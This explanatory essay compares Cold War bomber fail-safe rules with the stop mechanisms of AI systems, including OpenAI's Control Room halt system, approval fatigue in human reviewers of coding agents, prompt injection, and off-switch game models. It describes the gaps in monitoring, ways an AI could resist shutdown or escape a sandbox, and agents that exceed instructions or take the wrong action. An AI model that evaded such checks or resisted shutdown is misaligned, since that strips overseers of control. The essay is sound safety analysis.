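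OpenAI's reviews call for much more judgement than a bomber crew needed. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board provides oversight. A SAC crew only had to establish whether it had received a valid order, but the people who review a model have to work out whether it should be deployed, which is closer to the President's job of deciding whether to give the order.

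*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a September 2026 statement by OpenAI, proposes a similar condition for training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour. Training would stop by default unless someone had made the case for continuing. Ideally the documentation would be a "safety case", a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes this as an aspiration and concedes that such rigour is hard to achieve for AI because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

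The halt order works through a separate system. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system of that name tracks the company's research jobs and stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the steps:

1. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause the job directly.
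2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the permission check temporarily stores earlier results in a cache. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

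Control Room therefore recalls a job by withdrawing a permission that the job needs throughout its run. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects all requests that depend on it until the service returns. A bomber with a comparable system would have to renew its permission throughout the flight and would turn back if it got no reply. SAC's crews needed only one go order, and after they received it, a radio failure would no longer make them turn back.

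Control Room is also less strict than SAC's rule because, while the equipment works, a job continues unless someone or something orders a halt.

| System | If nobody sends an order | If the communication link or check fails |
|---|---|---|
| SAC bomber before a go order | Turns back at the fail-safe point | Turns back at the fail-safe point |
| AuthGuard-R, with no signed mission | Refuses the action | Refuses the action, except for authorised emergency actions |
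| Control Room | Lets the job continue | Stops the job's output until the service returns |

Control Room's default thus protects OpenAI against a broken halt system, but it doesn't help if OpenAI fails to notice a problem or if an alert never leads to a halt order. The French technology journalist Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, wrote that OpenAI had reason to revise its procedures after an AI got round its restrictions and an alert did not lead to the expected stop.

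Any time spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do comes on top of the 35 seconds. In a hypothetical job running 1,000 copies of a model, each writing 50 words a second, the copies would write 1.75 million words in 35 seconds. That matters less if the model is confined to a closed research environment than if it can act on the outside world. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company has separate emergency procedures for the services it offers the public.

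Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, makes the default a rule for the model itself, which must fail a task rather than work around the rules. For example, a model without permission to open a database would have to leave the task unfinished instead of looking for another way in. AuthGuard-R and Control Room can block a model from outside even if it proposes something other than the default, but a code of conduct protects people only if the model follows it, just as SAC depended on its crews to follow the fail-safe procedure.

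## Why a safe default may not be enough for AI

The turn-back rule suited SAC's bombers because they had a base to fly home to and SAC rarely expected to send them further. Many AI systems have no equivalent of flying home, and their operators want them to act all day. Unlike an aircraft, an advanced AI might also have a reason to avoid its default.

### When stopping does harm

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue of requirements for assessing AI products, compares two machines that use AI to recognise their surroundings. If the AI in a robot vacuum cleaner fails, the vacuum can switch off, but a driverless car in traffic may have to slow down gradually and send warning signals. To do that, the car still needs brakes, steering and some information about the road, so the fault that triggers the safe default can also interfere with carrying it out.

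Even a car that stops as designed can cause trouble. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its driverless taxis there to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the taxis sometimes requested remote confirmation before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests piled up, and delayed replies added to the congestion.

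At a hearing on the December power outage, city officials cited nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes by Waymo robotaxis, and a video showed fire trucks and buses stuck behind the taxis (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*). An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company, according to *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (KQED, 2026). Waymo told the state regulator that its stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026).

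Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable default for one car at one junction, but it worked badly when many cars needed an answer from the same remote service at once. Some taxis also blocked each other. A commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, pointed out that such a jam is hard to clear if the operator treats each car as independent.

Designers can respond by defining a safe state for each use and testing it. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* asks developers to decide which faults a system can work around and which should send it into a fail-safe state. They also have to set how fast the system must respond and how much damage they would accept while it does so. For example, a car that can no longer reliably locate an object can drive on briefly if the last known distance to the object was large relative to the car's speed. Otherwise, it should brake.

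In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A drafting proposal from May, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". Both phrases imply that some risk remains after the car carries out its default.

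This approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. The same agent might edit documents and manage a company's servers. Stopping halfway is harmless when it is editing a document but may not be when it is moving a database, and nobody can test a safe state for every job in advance.

### False orders and routine approval

Like the turn-back rule in *Fail-Safe*, a fail-closed gate does not protect against a false order. It would let a harmful action through if someone had approved it by mistake. AI agents can also receive false orders through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

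The usual remedy is independent confirmation. If two checks each miss 10 per cent of false orders, only 1 per cent get past both when the checks fail independently, compared with 10 per cent when they always fail together. Even partly shared faults remove much of the benefit. If half of each check's misses come from a common fault, about 5.3 per cent of false orders get through. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* therefore requires developers who rely on complementary safety measures to document that the measures are only weakly correlated.

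One of the checks on an AI agent is often a person who clicks "approve". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6 per cent of these commands, with the rate falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An AI model used as an automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

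Anthropic was arguing for its automated check, and the testers were not risking their own projects, but other research supports the same conclusion. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61 per cent. It was 70 per cent among developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices involving agents and 43 per cent among those who did not, so telling people about the risks may not make them more careful.

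*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used records of behaviour rather than self-reports to follow 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. The agents may have improved, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved.

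In Anthropic's experiment, a weak check also added little to a strong one. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands the AI missed were apparently harder for people to spot too.

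Designers can make a check more independent by limiting the information it receives. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. This prevents a persuasive excuse or a planted instruction from influencing the check directly. However, the check runs on another Claude model, so it may share some of the agent's blind spots.

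In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against its newer models when these protections were on. The evaluators had refined their attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who targeted the newer ones might do better.

### The off-switch game

A system that pursues goals may have a reason to avoid its default. Almost any task gives it one, because it can't finish the task if it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would still do better by leaving its off switch working. In the paper's model, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or defer by telling a human its plan and waiting. The human then either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

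Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who always judges correctly, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Deferring is worth more because the human's decision carries information the robot lacked.

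Real people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly at a rate e, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth 6 - 10e. This is better than acting only if e is below 0.4, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong about the plan. With these payoffs, any robot that leans towards acting should defer only to a human who errs less often than it would. A robot that is 99 per cent sure of its plan, for example, should defer only to someone who errs less than 1 per cent of the time.

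A robot that is certain its plan is good expects a payoff of 10 from acting and 10 - 10e from deferring. It gains nothing by deferring to a perfect human and loses by deferring to a fallible one. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) derives the same result for a fallible human in a related model.

The single error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less often when more is at stake. People who approve actions routinely, however, rarely block a good one but let most bad ones through. If the human in the example approved every good plan and, like Anthropic's testers, about 86 per cent of the bad ones, deferring would be worth only about 2.5, and the robot would lose most of its reason to ask.

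A machine is sometimes right to ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. But a machine with misplaced confidence might ignore a competent adult for the same reason, so they want designers to build in an accurate level of uncertainty. Too much uncertainty would make a machine easier to correct but less useful, and in their simulations the loss of usefulness was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from.

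An uncertain machine may also fail to defer when the human lacks information that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that deletes files for a user with perfect judgement. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the deletion code works on. Running new code on the old system crashes the computer and has a payoff of −5, while running old code on the new system has a payoff of −1. Code that matches the system has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one.

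If all four combinations are equally likely and the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average value of 1. The assistant can raise that average to 1.75 by running old code without asking and asking only about new code. It could also tell the user which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that a human who receives everything the machine knows can safely make every decision, but also that the best policy can defer less with a limited channel between the two than with no channel.

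### Giving an AI the goal of being shut down

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer proposes making shutdown an AI's main goal and useful work its second, which would remove its motive to resist shutdown. The AI would run in an inner sandbox, a closed computing environment, with a shutdown button just outside it and a much stronger outer sandbox around both. Designers would make the inner sandbox weak enough that an AI with any worrying ability could reach the button. For instance, visiting a certain public website could shut the AI down, so an AI that gained unrestricted web access would switch itself off. A less capable AI could not reach the button and would get on with its work.

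Conitzer foresees many ways this could fail. The AI might shut itself down destructively, or first create other AIs to make sure it stayed off. It might delay while it changed the world to improve its chances. It could also spend its time trying to escape instead of doing useful work, although Conitzer expects that designers could get it to give up soon. Imperfect training might also give it a different goal.

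People could defeat the arrangement too. After each shutdown, a company might strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the AI, until the AI was dangerous but could no longer reach the button. Or society might come to depend on an AI before the AI worked out how to switch itself off.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that the method would prevent dangerous AI under four assumptions:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to reach the button.
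2. Developers test an AI between those two levels before they build the dangerous one.
3. That AI presses the button immediately.
4. Developers then stop building stronger AIs.

A sudden jump in ability would violate the second assumption. The third holds only if developers can give an AI the goal they intend, which is much of the original problem, and the fourth holds only if companies give up a product because of a warning. Conitzer calls the assumptions "rather strong" and offers the method as an addition to other safeguards.

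### The cost of stopping too often

SAC's bombers were almost never meant to attack, so a rule that made them turn back caused little disruption in peacetime. An AI agent may act hundreds of times a day, and each needless stop interrupts its work.

While designing its automated check, Anthropic measured how often it blocked harmless actions. A fast filter that leaned towards blocking stopped 8.5 per cent of real actions that were harmless. A second, more careful review of the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4 per cent. But the check then missed 17 per cent of a small set of real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, up from 6.6 per cent. This is the same always/never dilemma, but caution causes much more disruption here because the agent acts so often.

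Frequent stops tempt operators to loosen the default. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo said it had introduced its confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" and was updating its cars to cross junctions with unlit traffic lights "more decisively". The update may well be the right decision, but an operator sees every needless stop and may never learn which stops prevented an accident.

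A more selective rule would require authorisation only for consequential or irreversible actions, much as RAND separated preparing for a war from starting one. In August 2026 Anthropic began making a version of this the default in Claude Code. The agent can freely read files and edit those in its own project, since the user can undo the edits. An automated check examines most other actions and aims to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking a person for approval. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code.

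Asking less often might also make people pay more attention. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its individual permission requests, although they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. Asking less often would not be enough by itself, because Anthropic's testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

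The selective rule also depends on recognising which actions are consequential. A command routinely used to upload code to a company's private store could leak the company's secrets if aimed at a public site. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. If the system that decides when to ask misclassifies such an action as minor, nobody gets the chance to refuse it. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.
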